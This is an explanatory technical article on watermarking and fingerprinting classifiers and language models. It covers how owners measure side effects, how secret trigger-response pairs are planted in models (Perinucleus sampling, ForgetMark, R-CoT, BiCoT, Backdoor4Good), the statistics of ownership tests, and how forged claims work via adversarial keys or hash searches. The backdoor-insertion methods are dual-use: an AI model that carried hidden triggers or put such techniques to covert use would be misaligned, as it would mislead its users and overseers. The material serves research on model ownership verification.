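OnlineHD and the third type, AdaptHD, change a prototype only when the classifier gets an example wrong. Both learned at least 47 of the 50 keys on average at 1% exposure, because they kept correcting the keys that were still wrong. AdaptHD never lost more than 0.13 points of accuracy. Neural networks tend to do something similar, since the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the wanted label. The neural networks in the study learned nearly all the keys at 1% exposure, but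 Poursiami and colleagues varied the exposure only for Vanilla HDC, so their results don't show how much more accuracy a neural network loses when the keys are shown more often.

None of the experiments in the table reports how often the original and watermarked models agree, so a customer can't learn from them how many individual answers a watermark changed. Poursiami and colleagues measure agreement only between watermarked models and copies trained on those models' answers. Yang and colleagues report the closest figure, a "function preserve rate" of around 99.0% with 60 keys. They define it only as preserved prediction capability, which could mean the share of answers that stayed the same or the share of accuracy that remained.

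### Comparing the two models

To measure agreement, the owner keeps the original model, runs both models on the same inputs and counts how often their labels match:

agreement rate = (number of inputs with f_w(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs)

Checking that the network's other outputs are unchanged requires no true labels, so the owner can use recent customer queries as well as a standard test set. These inputs must not have been used in training or in choosing which weights to change. The owner should also set the acceptable rate of changed outputs before looking at the results.

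Suppose the owner of the CIFAR-10 classifier compares the models on 10,000 test pictures and finds 60 disagreements. In 30 cases the answer went from right to wrong, in 25 it went from wrong to right, and in 5 it went from one wrong label to another. Five fewer answers are correct, so test accuracy has fallen by 0.05 percentage points, which looks negligible. The agreement rate is 99.4%.

The next step is to sort the disagreements by class, in case one class has most of them. Each class has 1,000 test pictures. An even spread would put six disagreements in each class, while 40 among the ships would mean that the answer changed for 4% of ships. Recording which label replaced which also helps, because many new "airplane" answers would suggest that a key sample with that required label has changed the network's answers on nearby pictures.

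To catch shifts in confidence, the owner can compare the probabilities that the original and watermarked networks give for each picture, and report the average KL divergence and the largest single change. If customers act on a confidence threshold, the owner should count how many pictures cross it in either direction.

A random test set will contain few inputs close to the keys, or none, so the owner has to make them. Suitable inputs depend on the kind of key:

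- For abstract pictures, the owner can use other abstract pictures and slightly altered versions of the keys.
- For relabelled photographs, the most similar photographs of the same class are the ones most at risk.
- For stamped photographs, the owner can try different words, colours and positions, as well as real photographs that contain lettering.
- For keys near the boundary, the original photographs and other small alterations of them show how far the boundary has moved.

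The comparison should again be between the original model and the watermarked one. Poursiami and colleagues ran 36,000 negative trials for each dataset, some of them testing watermarked models with someone else's keys, and the models' answers matched the keys' labels about as often as chance predicts. This is good evidence about false accusations but not about unwanted changes, because the other keys' labels were random. A model would match them at the same rate whether or not the watermark had changed its answers on those pictures.

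If the owner added the watermark by training a finished network further, some of the disagreements with the original may come from the extra training rather than the keys. To check, the owner can give another copy of the original the same extra training without the keys. If that copy disagrees with the original on 50 pictures, and the watermarked model disagrees with the original on 60, the keys probably account for only a small part of the change. Any promise to customers should still cover all 60, because customers experience every change, whatever its cause.

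### How much a clean result proves

Even a test without a single disagreement leaves room for some. Let p be the true disagreement rate, the probability that the two models differ on a randomly drawn input. The probability of seeing no disagreement on n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

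(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 inputs, p is about 0.03%, so a service that answers a million queries a day could still give up to 300 changed answers daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the owner would need about three million inputs without a disagreement. For a single class with 1,000 test pictures, the limit is 0.3%.

| Disagreements found in 10,000 inputs | True rate could be as high as (95% confidence) |
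|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 60 | 0.74% |
| 83 | 1.00% |

An owner who has promised customers at most 1% disagreement can thus accept up to 83 disagreements in this test. With 95 disagreements, the sample rate would be below 1%, but the test wouldn't show that the true rate is also below 1%.

These limits apply only if the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs customers will send. A perfect result on CIFAR-10 photographs proves little about blurry pictures from a security camera. The limits also concern averages, so they can hold even if the network always fails on inputs that are rare enough. Inputs close to the keys therefore need a separate test.

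### What the MPAI standard asks for

MPAI has developed a common procedure for testing how much a watermark affects a network. An early version divides the work between the provider of the watermarking method and an independent tester. The tester chooses training and test data and sends the provider M unmarked networks and D different messages for the watermark to carry. The provider returns one watermarked copy of each network for each message, or M × D networks in total. The tester then runs the unmarked and marked networks on the same test data and reports the quality of both sets of outputs.

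This design avoids two weaknesses of many published experiments. The provider doesn't receive the test data, so it can't tune the watermark to that data, and the results cover several networks and messages instead of one combination that may have worked by chance.

In the evaluation chapter of version 1.0, MPAI defines the effect of a watermark as

impact = |performance without mark − performance with mark| / performance without mark × 100

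For image classifiers, performance means accuracy. The accuracy of Adi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch rose from 93.42% to 93.81%, which would be an impact of 0.42%. The formula counts improvements and losses alike, which suits an owner who wants no change in either direction.

The published impact values make more sense as percentage changes in the error rate than as changes in accuracy. One watermarked classifier has an impact of 175, and accuracy can't fall by more than 100% of its value. If the values are changes in the error rate, the impacts of 2 to 11 for a weight-based mark in one of the test networks would mean that an error rate of 10% changed by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

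Impact compares two averages and doesn't measure how often the networks agree. The tester already has both networks' outputs on the same test data, so they could count the disagreements without further queries.

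## Key and response pairs in language models

The agreement rate compares one label from each model, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The owner therefore has to state the requirement in terms of probabilities.

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives the reply y to the prompt x, and p_w(y | x) the same probability for the watermarked model. The requirement is then:

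- for every key x in K, p(t(x) | x) ≤ α and p_w(t(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ;
- for every other prompt x, the distance between p_w(· | x) and p(· | x) is at most ε.

The dot stands for all possible replies, and the owner chooses the small tolerances α (alpha), δ (delta) and ε. KL divergence is one way to measure the distance. If α is 1.5% and δ is 1%, an owner who sends 100 keys can expect at least 99 required responses from the marked model and at most one or two from the original.

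Papers on language models usually call a key and its response a fingerprint. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ideal formula for such pairs. Training can rarely satisfy it exactly, and small differences add up over a long reply. If the mark moves 0.1% of the probability from some tokens to others at every step, a 500-token reply may come out the same only 61% of the time (0.999^500), even when the random draws of the marked and unmarked models are matched as closely as possible. The other replies could be just as good, in which case a quality test wouldn't reveal the change.

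### Differing without being wrong

With some prompts, the owner of a language model can require a response that the original model rarely gives but that nobody would call wrong. If the key is "For breakfast, my grandmother always made", the original model's most probable next token might be "toast", but the owner could require "rice", which is also a reasonable continuation. This is seldom possible when an image classifier must assign one of ten labels to a clear photograph. It is also difficult with factual prompts. If the key asks for the capital of France, almost any uncommon answer is false.

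Early fingerprints did not use this freedom. *Instructional Fingerprint* (2024) trains a model to give one fixed response to several meaningless strings. For comparison, *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) rebuilt this method using 128 training examples. Eight were keys made of random or encrypted strings, all with the same Japanese response. Another eight were similar strings without that response, to discourage the model from giving it to every odd-looking input. The remaining 112 were ordinary instructions meant to preserve normal behaviour. A suspect model failed the check if it gave the exact response to any of the eight keys.

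Meaningless keys are unlikely to come up in normal use, but an operator can filter them out. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) say in *From Construction to Injection* that natural sentences pass a filter, but a customer might enter one by accident. As a compromise, they translate some words of an English sentence into other languages. From the versions that mix languages enough, they keep the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They also accept any of several responses to each key, so t(x) becomes a set.

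The choice of response matters as much as the choice of key. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) tested two older designs, one with random tokens as both key and response and one with natural English keys and random responses. A random response to a natural question is usually nonsense, and the original model gives it almost no probability, so training has to change the model a lot. Their method keeps the natural keys but chooses the responses more carefully.

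### Perinucleus sampling

The method is named after the nucleus, the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold t. Many services already use the nucleus to generate text, drawing only from the tokens inside it. Perinucleus sampling picks a token just outside it, in four steps:

1. Send the key to the original model and sort the possible next tokens from most to least probable.
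2. Set aside tokens from the top until their combined probability reaches t.
3. Take the next k tokens as candidates.
4. Pick one of the candidates at random. It becomes the required response.

With t = 0.8 and k = 3, the values Nasery and colleagues use, an invented distribution for the breakfast key might look like this:

| Next token | Original probability | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
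| toast | 0.40 | 0.40 | Set aside |
| eggs | 0.25 | 0.65 | Set aside |
| porridge | 0.17 | 0.82 | Set aside |
| pancakes | 0.05 | 0.87 | Candidate |
| rice | 0.03 | 0.90 | Candidate |
| soup | 0.02 | 0.92 | Candidate |
| all others | 0.08 | 1.00 | Not considered |

If the random choice falls on "rice", training has to raise its probability from 3% to nearly 100%.

The second step makes the response distinctive. Other models have learned from similar text, so they are likely to favour "toast" or "eggs" too. This step also guarantees that the response is never the original's most probable token, so t(x) ≠ f(x) for a service that always picks the top token. The third step keeps the response plausible, because the candidates are the most probable tokens that remain. The random choice prevents someone who has the original model and knows the method from working out the response with certainty,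 and it limits how often unrelated models match.

In the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the chosen responses had an average probability of 0.014 under the original model. The cross-entropy loss is about 4.3 for a token with that probability and about 13.8 for a token with a probability of one in a million, so the chosen responses are easier to learn than random ones. Training has to bring the loss close to zero, and a larger starting loss generally requires a larger change to the weights, with more risk of changing other outputs.

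Raising t moves the candidates further down the probability ranking, and raising k adds less probable ones. Either change makes other models less likely to match the response by accident, but also brings the response closer to a random token. Nasery and colleagues compared the marked model's benchmark scores across a range of values for both before adopting t = 0.8 and k = 3.

None of the four steps checks whether a candidate makes sense. If the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% after "The capital of France is", the nucleus contains only that token, and "Lyon" could be among the next three. An owner who wants to avoid false statements should choose open-ended keys or review the selected pairs.

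### Holding the other replies in place

Training on thousands of pairs alone would gradually change the model's other replies. Nasery and colleagues counteract this in two ways.

The first is to average the weights with the original model's during training. If a weight started at 0.40 and training has moved it to 0.48, an equal average brings it back to 0.44. Changes needed for the pairs will reappear in later training steps, while accidental ones tend to fade. The parameter λ, which they set to 0.75, controls the strength of the averaging.

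The second is to mix in text that the original model generated, with a mixing parameter β of 0.25. This corresponds to using f(x) as the target for a classifier's ordinary pictures. The marked model learns to continue ordinary text the way the original did, including its habits and mistakes. *Instructional Fingerprint* instead takes its 112 ordinary examples from a public collection of instructions and answers. These can preserve a model's general ability to follow instructions, but they also pull its replies towards the collection's style.

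### How many pairs fit

Nasery and colleagues measured harm by the average score on six benchmarks covering subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics. With random responses, the score fell sharply once they inserted more than 256 pairs. With Perinucleus responses and both safeguards, they inserted 24,576 pairs, 96 times as many, into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in the score.

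The result doesn't fully carry over to other models, where the score fell by about 5% in relative terms (for example, from 60 to 57). The capacity is also based on benchmark scores, not the distance between p_w and p, so it doesn't show that the second condition holds for any particular ε.

Each check exposes the keys it uses, but with 24,576 pairs an owner could run more than 1,200 checks using 20 new keys each time. Owners can also put a different set of pairs in each customer's copy, so that they can tell whose copy leaked and one exposed set doesn't compromise the others.

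Separate key sets fail if customers work together. Two customers can send every prompt to both copies and withhold the reply whenever the copies disagree, which blocks nearly all the keys if each is in only one copy. The owner can instead give the copies overlapping sets, for example by flipping a coin for each key and each customer to decide whether that customer's copy gets the key. Each copy then carries about 12,288 of the 24,576 pairs, and three colluding customers share about 3,072 of them. Their copies agree on those shared keys, so comparing replies doesn't expose them.

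The shared keys also identify the group. If ten customers collude, they have only about 24 keys in common, but the probability that an innocent customer's copy contains all 24 is about one in 17 million. With only 256 pairs, ten colluders would probably share none. Nasery and colleagues show in theory and in experiments that using more fingerprints protects against such coalitions.

### Removing an answer

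In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reverse the first condition. They start with responses that the original model gives confidently and train it to stop giving them. If v is the original's answer, p(v | x) must be high before marking and p_w(v | x) must be close to zero afterwards. Any other reply counts as a match, so the owner doesn't have to choose a t(x).

GPT-4 generated 500 candidate questions with specific, verifiable answers. The researchers asked the original model each question three times and kept as keys the 100 questions with the most confident and consistent answers. They then trained the model to lower the probability of those answers, and included 900 ordinary examples in the training to preserve its other abilities. In one version of the check, a key matches if the probability of the old answer is below 0.001. The other version needs only the model's reply,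 and a key matches if that reply shares almost no wording with the old answer. The marked model matched every key in both versions.

The keys look natural, with an average perplexity of 56 under the older language model GPT-2, compared with 245 for those in *Instructional Fingerprint*. But if the original model answered a factual question correctly, the marked model has to answer it incorrectly or evade it, and customers might well ask that question. A model that never knew the answers could also look like a copy. The unmarked Llama-3-8B, which the researchers used as an unrelated model, gave the original's answers an average probability of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the original itself. The researchers set their thresholds on unrelated models so that almost none matched by accident, but a much weaker model would be a harder test.

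### Marks in the visible reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, so the owner can also use a key that changes those steps. In *R-CoT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to add unnecessary checking steps when a mathematics problem contains "thgirypoc" ("copyright" backwards). The final answer should stay the same.

The model learns through rewards, rather than examples, to add extra checks to its reasoning when a problem contains the trigger. It generates several solutions to each problem, and a program scores them. The program gives points for correct answers, the right format and, on problems with the trigger, extra checks in the reasoning section. Training then makes solutions with above-average scores more probable. On two problem sets, the marked models added the extra checks to at least 99.8% of problems with the trigger and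 to none without it.

However, the judge has to send a special system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) along with the trigger, and many services don't let customers change this prompt. Zhang and colleagues used the same prompt in training to bring out the extra steps. An unmarked model might also add checks if its instructions encouraged them. The researchers calculated their rate of false activations from the marked model's replies to problems without the trigger, so it doesn't show whether an unmarked model would do this.

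Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes within the Reasoning*, do without a trigger. Their method, BiCoT, puts the mark into the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally at each token. The owner chooses a secret direction, v, which is a list of the same length. Training turns the hidden states towards v at the tokens that most affect the answer, which in mathematics are mostly digits, and keeps the others at right angles to it. For normalised states h, the two parts of this loss are:

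- ‖h − v‖² at the selected tokens, which is zero when h points along v;
- (h · v)² at the other tokens, which is zero when h is at right angles to v.

Another part of the loss penalises the KL divergence between the marked and original models' next-token probabilities after the same preceding text. This trains directly for the second condition, but it conflicts with making the mark detectable. The judge detects the mark by sending ordinary prompts and looking for small, systematic shifts in the probabilities of certain tokens. Every prompt that produces marked reasoning is in effect a key, so the changes can't be confined to a secret key set. The owner has to find a shift large enough to detect but small enough for customers to accept. Verification also requires a service that returns the probabilities of its top tokens, so it doesn't work where customers see only text.

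### One trigger for every prompt

A system prompt can also contain the trigger. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, propose this for several purposes, including switching on safety rules and identifying a model. Their requirement has the form of the ideal formula, with a desired behaviour replacing t(x) whenever the trigger is present. For identification, that behaviour is a fixed line naming the owner. They trained four models on 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. All four gave the line whenever the trigger was present and never otherwise.

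The trigger works with any user message, just as the sticker works on any stop sign. The set of key inputs is therefore enormous, but customers can't send one by accident as long as the owner controls the system prompt. In an ownership dispute, the suspect controls it, so the owner would have to get the service to accept a system prompt or hope that the trigger also works in an ordinary message. The design is therefore better suited to identifying the owner's own deployments than to finding stolen copies.

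### Weights made on request

The other methods require a new round of training for each set of pairs. Chen and colleagues instead train a second network, called a generator, which takes a description of the pair as input and produces the change in weights. One description pairs a long string of mixed Japanese, Chinese and Cyrillic characters with the response "Time Changes Everything". Training a generator takes 25 to 120 hours on one graphics processor, but it can then produce each new fingerprint in a single pass, which would suit an owner with hundreds of customers.

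The generator outputs a low-rank adapter, a compact way of changing a large table of weights. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has nearly 17 million entries. The adapter consists of two narrow tables, here one with 8 columns and one with 8 rows, whose product is added to the large table. Together they contain only 65,536 numbers, but their product can change all 17 million entries. The adapter takes little storage or bandwidth, but its small size doesn't limit how much the model's replies change.

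Chen and colleagues tested generators for 15 models on 300 new descriptions each and report success rates of 96% to 100%. Their definition of success is much weaker than requiring a nearly certain response. They generated 100 replies with the trigger and 100 without it, and counted a success if the two sets differed significantly in their similarity to the target. A pair would pass easily if only ten of the triggered replies matched the target exactly and all other replies were completely unlike it, whereas the first condition with δ at 1% would require 99 matches.

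### What the benchmarks measure

Most of these papers check whether behaviour is unchanged by scoring the model on questions with known answers. The table gives some of the reported changes in score, in percentage points.

| Method | Test | Change after marking |
|---|---|---|
| ForgetMark, 100 keys | Average of 18 tasks | −0.9 |
| ForgetMark, 200 keys | Average of 18 tasks | −4.7 |
| R-CoT, Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | +2.94 |
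| BiCoT, Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.83 |
| BiCoT, Qwen2.5-7B | Spotting ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) | −5.37 |
| BiCoT, Qwen2.5-7B | Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | +6.13 |
| Prompt2Fingerprint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | −5.50 |
| Prompt2Fingerprint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | +19.51 |

*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) argues that inserting a fingerprint inevitably reduces a model's utility somewhat because it changes the weights. The gains in the table suggest that the weights can change without this loss. However, a large gain also breaks an owner's promise of unchanged behaviour. The reading test has 4,848 questions, so a rise of 19.51 points means that at least 946 answers went from wrong to right. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ordinary instructions they mixed into training made the models better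 at following instructions. Those ordinary instructions came from the same kind of public collection that *Instructional Fingerprint* uses. R-CoT's gain may have a similar cause, since its training included school mathematics problems.

Averages hide such changes. For the Qwen model in the last two rows, the average over three tests rose by 4.4 points even though the science score fell. Over all 15 of Lu and colleagues' tests, the average rose by about 1.1 points, while individual scores rose or fell by as much as 6 points.

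Every marked model in Backdoor4Good scored 0.50 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing between the two possible answers would achieve the same score, so this test can't reveal harm from the marking. The other scores varied more across the four uses of the trigger than Li and colleagues suggest when they call the results nearly identical. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the Qwen model scored 0.86 when trained for safety rules and 0.76 when trained for identification.

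Multiple-choice questions also reveal little about how a model writes. In their work on mixed-language keys, Li and colleagues therefore add open-ended requests, which can expose clumsy or repetitive replies, and measure perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity covers far more tokens than a multiple-choice test but, as with accuracy, gains in some places can offset losses in others.

A benchmark is also unlikely to include prompts that set off a fingerprint by accident. *CTCC* (2025) describes a fingerprint triggered by a relation between several turns of a conversation. It reports false activation rates of 2.4% for *Instructional Fingerprint* and up to 10% for Chain & Hash, which uses a hash to pair keys with responses. At 2.4%, a service that receives a million prompts a day would give the secret response to 24,000 of them. CTCC's own fingerprint didn't activate on any of 5,000 ordinary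 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.06% at 95% confidence.

An owner who kept the original can test the second condition more directly by comparing the two models' probabilities, as for a classifier. The owner must give both models the same preceding text at every position, because once two replies diverge, later differences may result from the first one. Prompts close to the breakfast key could mention a grandfather or ask about lunch. A sharp rise in the probability of "rice" on these prompts would show that the change has spread.

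## How many matching answers prove ownership

Whether the keys are pictures or prompts, the judge counts the number m of the M keys on which the suspect model gave the required output. Raising the threshold for m lowers the false-positive rate but raises the missed-detection rate, the probability that a real copy falls short of the threshold.

### How often luck produces a match

If the owner draws each key's label at random from ten classes, an independent model matches each key with probability 1/10, independently of the other keys. This holds even for a model that answers "frog" to everything, because the randomness comes from the owner's draw.

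Nasery and colleagues obtain their guarantee for language models the same way. The owner picks each response at random from k candidates and keeps the choice secret, so an independent model matches a pair with probability at most 1/k.

Let p be the highest probability with which an independent model matches any one key, and X the number of keys it matches. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent events strays above its average, then gives

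P(X ≥ m) ≤ exp(−2M(m/M − p)²), provided m/M is greater than p.

The derivation has three steps:

1. For any positive number s, X ≥ m exactly when e^(sX) ≥ e^(sm). A positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level, so P(X ≥ m) is at most the average of e^(s(X − m)).
2. Because the keys are independent, the average of e^(s(X − Mp)) is a product of M factors, one for each key. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), so P(X ≥ m) ≤ exp(Ms²/8 − s(m − Mp)).
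3. The right-hand side is smallest when s = 4(m/M − p), which gives the bound. The condition that m/M exceeds p keeps s positive.

### Ten classes and random labels

Suppose an owner requires 90% of the keys to match and wants a false-positive rate of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. With p = 0.1, the bound requires

M ≥ 40 · ln 2 / (2 · (0.9 − 0.1)²) = 27.7 / 1.28 ≈ 21.7,

so 22 keys are enough. Since 90% of 22 is 19.8, the suspect model has to match at least 20.

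The bound requires more keys than necessary. The exact binomial probabilities of 20, 21 and 22 matches add up to about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸, or 2⁻⁵⁹. By the exact calculation, 15 keys with 14 matches would meet the target. If the owner redraws labels that agree with the original model's answer, the owner chooses from nine labels instead of ten, so p rises to 1/9 and the bound requires 23 keys.

Adi and colleagues derive a minimum number of keys from the same inequality, but the formula in both versions of their paper can't be right. With L classes, a share ε of keys that a copy may miss, and a target of 2⁻ⁿ, they give

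M > n · ln 2 / (1/L + ε − 1).

For ten classes and ε = 10%, the denominator is −0.8, so any number of keys would do, even none. The required match rate is 1 − ε and the chance rate is 1/L, so the correct version is

M ≥ n · ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/L)²).

Reversing the sign of the printed denominator isn't enough to correct the formula. With n = 40, the changed formula would give 35 keys for ten classes, which is more than necessary, but only 70 for two classes, where the bound requires 87.

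An owner who uses the smallest key set that controls false positives may still miss many copies. If a modified copy keeps each required output independently with probability 90%, there is a 38% chance that it matches fewer than 20 of 22 keys and the judge misses it. With 100 keys, the bound lets the owner require only 48 matches at the same false-positive rate. Even a copy that keeps each output with probability 60% would then escape only about 0.6% of the time.

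### A thousand language-model pairs

With 1,024 pairs and k = 3, the guarantee allows an independent model to match a third of them, or 341 on average. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, the threshold is

m ≥ M/3 + √(M · ln(10⁶) / 2) = 341.3 + 84.1 = 425.4,

which means 426 matches, or 41.6% of the pairs. The exact calculation gives 415, and the exact false-positive rate at 426 is about one in 50 million.

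| Key set | Chance of a match, p | Target false-positive rate | Matches needed (bound) | Matches needed (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 pictures, ten classes | 1/10 | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 20 | 17 |
| 100 pictures, ten classes | 1/10 | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 48 | 37 |
| 20 pairs, k = 3 | 1/3 | 10⁻⁶ | 19 | 18 |
| 1,024 pairs, k = 3 | 1/3 | 10⁻⁶ | 426 | 415 |

A test with 20 pairs can still prove ownership if a copy has lost two of the required responses, and a test with 1,024 pairs can do so even if the copy has lost more than half.

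Most independent models should match far fewer than a third of the pairs, since p = 1/3 assumes that a model always answers with one of the three candidates. An owner could measure the match rates of other models and lower the threshold, but would then have evidence only about those models instead of a guarantee for all independent models.

### Keys that match together

Hoeffding's bound fails when the keys aren't independent. For example, a photograph classifier unrelated to the owner's may give 100 handwritten 1s the same label. If that label is equally likely to be any of the ten classes and the owner requires "airplane" for all of them, the classifier matches all 100 keys with probability 10%. The bound with p = 0.1 and a threshold of 90 would put the false-positive rate below 10⁻⁵⁵. Adding more 1s doesn't lower the 10%, because the owner made only one random choice for all of them.

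Language-model fingerprints that use one response for all the keys have the same problem. Eight matches are not eight separate pieces of evidence, so the ownership claim depends on how unlikely an unmarked model is to give that response at all.

Independent models can also match more often than the number of classes suggests. Liu and colleagues generated keys honestly for several schemes and recorded the highest match rate among independent models. The rate was 10% on CIFAR-10 for random labels on unrelated pictures, as expected. For a scheme whose keys closely resemble ordinary photographs, the rate was 23% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on a ten-class selection from ImageNet.

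A false positive from robot control shows how such errors can go unnoticed. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) watermarked models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. Instead of counting matching keys, the judge replaces some of the suspect model's internal modules with special ones, including a detector that returns the probability that the model is marked. Sun and colleagues trained the detector on the marked model and two unmarked reference models.

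One variant added the detector but not the module that activates the mark. This detector's confidence that a model was marked averaged 99.90% for the marked model, but also 98.01% for an official release of a different model, which was unmarked. Sun and colleagues attribute the false result to overfitting, meaning the detector had learned peculiarities of its training models that didn't carry over to others. The design they chose gave 0.01% on the same unmarked model. The 98.01% figure varied by only about half a percentage point, so repeating the test on that model would have made the false result look more reliable.

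### Testing on independent models

Owners should therefore run the whole test on many independent models before relying on it. These models should vary in design and training data, and some should be adversarially trained. If the owner started from a public model, the test should also include that model and others derived from it. None of the models should have been used to choose the keys or train a detector.

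The spread of the match rates matters as well as the average. With 100 independent keys and p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 3, so nearly every independent model should match between 1 and 19 keys. If nine models match four or five keys each and a tenth matches 60, the average is still about 10, but the keys clearly aren't independent.

Such tests can reveal a broken assumption but can't confirm a tiny false-positive rate. If 20 independent models all fail the ownership test, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and even 300 models would only lower that limit to 1%. Twenty networks of the same design, trained on the same pictures, are weaker evidence than 20 varied ones because they may share peculiarities. The small rates in the worked cases come from the owner's random draw, and nobody can verify that draw by testing models.

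### Keys chosen to fit the suspect model

A dishonest accuser chooses the answers instead of drawing them at random. The easiest fraud is to copy them from the suspect's own service. Requiring the accuser to publish a commitment to the answers before the suspect model exists prevents this.

A simple way for the owner to commit to a label is to join it to a long random string, hash the result and publish the hash. To open the commitment, the owner reveals the label and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash. Without the string, anyone could hash all ten possible labels and see which one matches. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment on a dated public record such as a blockchain.

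Liu and colleagues also put the accuser's identity and model into the commitment, which ties the keys to one claimant. They note that most schemes don't require a date, and they know of no existing model with a dated commitment.

An accuser who has made a dated commitment can still choose which keys to open. Suppose an accuser commits to 1,000 keys with random labels from ten classes. An independent model will match about 100 by chance, and the accuser can open 20 of those and present a perfect score. The judge should choose which keys to open, or score all 1,000. An accuser could also commit to thousands of complete key sets and use only the one that happens to fit, so the judge needs to know how many commitments the accuser has made.

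Adi and colleagues check that the required labels are wrong, so an accuser can't use ordinary photographs with their correct labels as evidence. But this check can't protect schemes that deliberately require correct answers, such as frontier stitching. It also helps little with open-ended prompts to a language model, where many different responses are acceptable.

### False claims with a valid date

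Adi and colleagues offer a proof that nobody can prepare keys in advance that will match an unknown model. The proof divides the accuser's pictures into those with a true label and those without one. An accurate model usually labels the first group correctly, so it rarely gives the wrong labels that the accuser needs. On the second group, it matches the accuser's labels about one time in ten. The proof is weak on the first group because a model's accuracy is an average over ordinary pictures, and an accuser can look for exceptional ones.

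Adversarial examples, the kind of slightly altered pictures that frontier stitching starts from, are such exceptions, and those that fool one network often fool others trained for the same task. Liu and colleagues used this to make false claims against models that didn't exist yet when the accuser chose the keys:

1. The accuser trains a network on pictures similar to those that competitors will use, along with several other networks for practice.
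2. The accuser takes 100 ordinary pictures and changes each pixel value by at most 16 of its 255 levels, in the directions that best fool all these networks.
3. The accuser records the resulting wrong labels as the required outputs and publishes a dated commitment.

The accuser then waits for a competitor to release a model. The keys pass every check in the procedure because their date is early enough, their labels are wrong and the accuser's own model outputs those labels. Once Liu and colleagues had trained the networks, they prepared the 100 pictures in less than 20 minutes.

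The table gives the results against Adi and colleagues' scheme at three thresholds, for suspect models whose design and training data differed from the accuser's. The lowest threshold was the highest match rate of any independent model, the highest threshold was the lowest match rate of any real copy, and the third was the average match rate over models of both kinds.

| Suspect model | Match rate in the false claim | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
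|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Ten-class ImageNet classifier | 72.6% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon's Rekognition face service | 68.4% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

All three claims succeed. The CIFAR-10 claim would pass a 93% threshold, and a judge who applied Hoeffding's bound with p = 0.1 would put the probability of such a match by luck at about 10⁻⁶². That calculation assumes random labels, but the accuser didn't draw these at random. A 90% threshold would have rejected the other two claims, but more modified copies would also go undetected.

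As one defence, Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train independent models, run them on the keys, and reject the claim if they all appear stolen too. This works only with dated commitments, because an accuser who has already seen the suspect model can make pictures that fool only that model. An accuser could also study the judge's models through repeated disputes, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting disputes or making them costly.

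Adversarial training can defend a suspect model against false matches. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the middle threshold, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

The most direct defence is for the judge to choose the keys. But every owner would then have to involve the judge before releasing a model, even though few will ever have a dispute. It would be enough for the judge to draw only the labels, after the owner has committed to the pictures. An independent model would then match each key with probability 1/10, no matter how the owner chose the pictures, and Hoeffding's bound would apply again.

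### Chain & Hash

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, take the choice of response away from the owner. The owner writes a set Q of ten questions and a list R of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "That's correct". For each question q, the owner computes

j = Hash(q ‖ Q ‖ R) mod 256,

where ‖ means joining the texts together. The result is a number from 0 to 255 that selects the response from the list. The owner then trains the model to begin its reply to q with that response. To check a claim, the judge recomputes the hashes and asks the suspect model the ten questions. Two matches are enough.

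In Chain & Hash, each hash covers all ten questions, so changing one question changes all ten hashes. A forger who needs ten matches therefore has to find them all at once, and each attempt succeeds with probability (1/256)¹⁰, or 2⁻⁸⁰. If each hash covered only its own question, q, a forger could ask the suspect model one question after another and keep those where the reply happened to fit the hash. That would take about 256 attempts per match, or 2,560 for all ten.

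But an ownership claim needs only two matches, which makes forgery much easier. Suppose an accuser asks someone else's model 20 yes-or-no questions and gets replies that all begin with a response from the list. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of these questions. For each choice, there is about a 0.07% chance that the hashes produce at least two matches, so the accuser can expect to find one that works after about 1,500 attempts on an ordinary computer. Russinovich and colleagues maintain that nobody can forge a claim without fine-tuning the model, but their calculation assumes that the forger must match every question.

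Requiring six matches would raise the expected number of attempts to more than a trillion. A marked model that gives each response with 90% probability would still pass 99.8% of the time. A dated commitment to the questions and the response list also prevents this search if it predates the suspect model.

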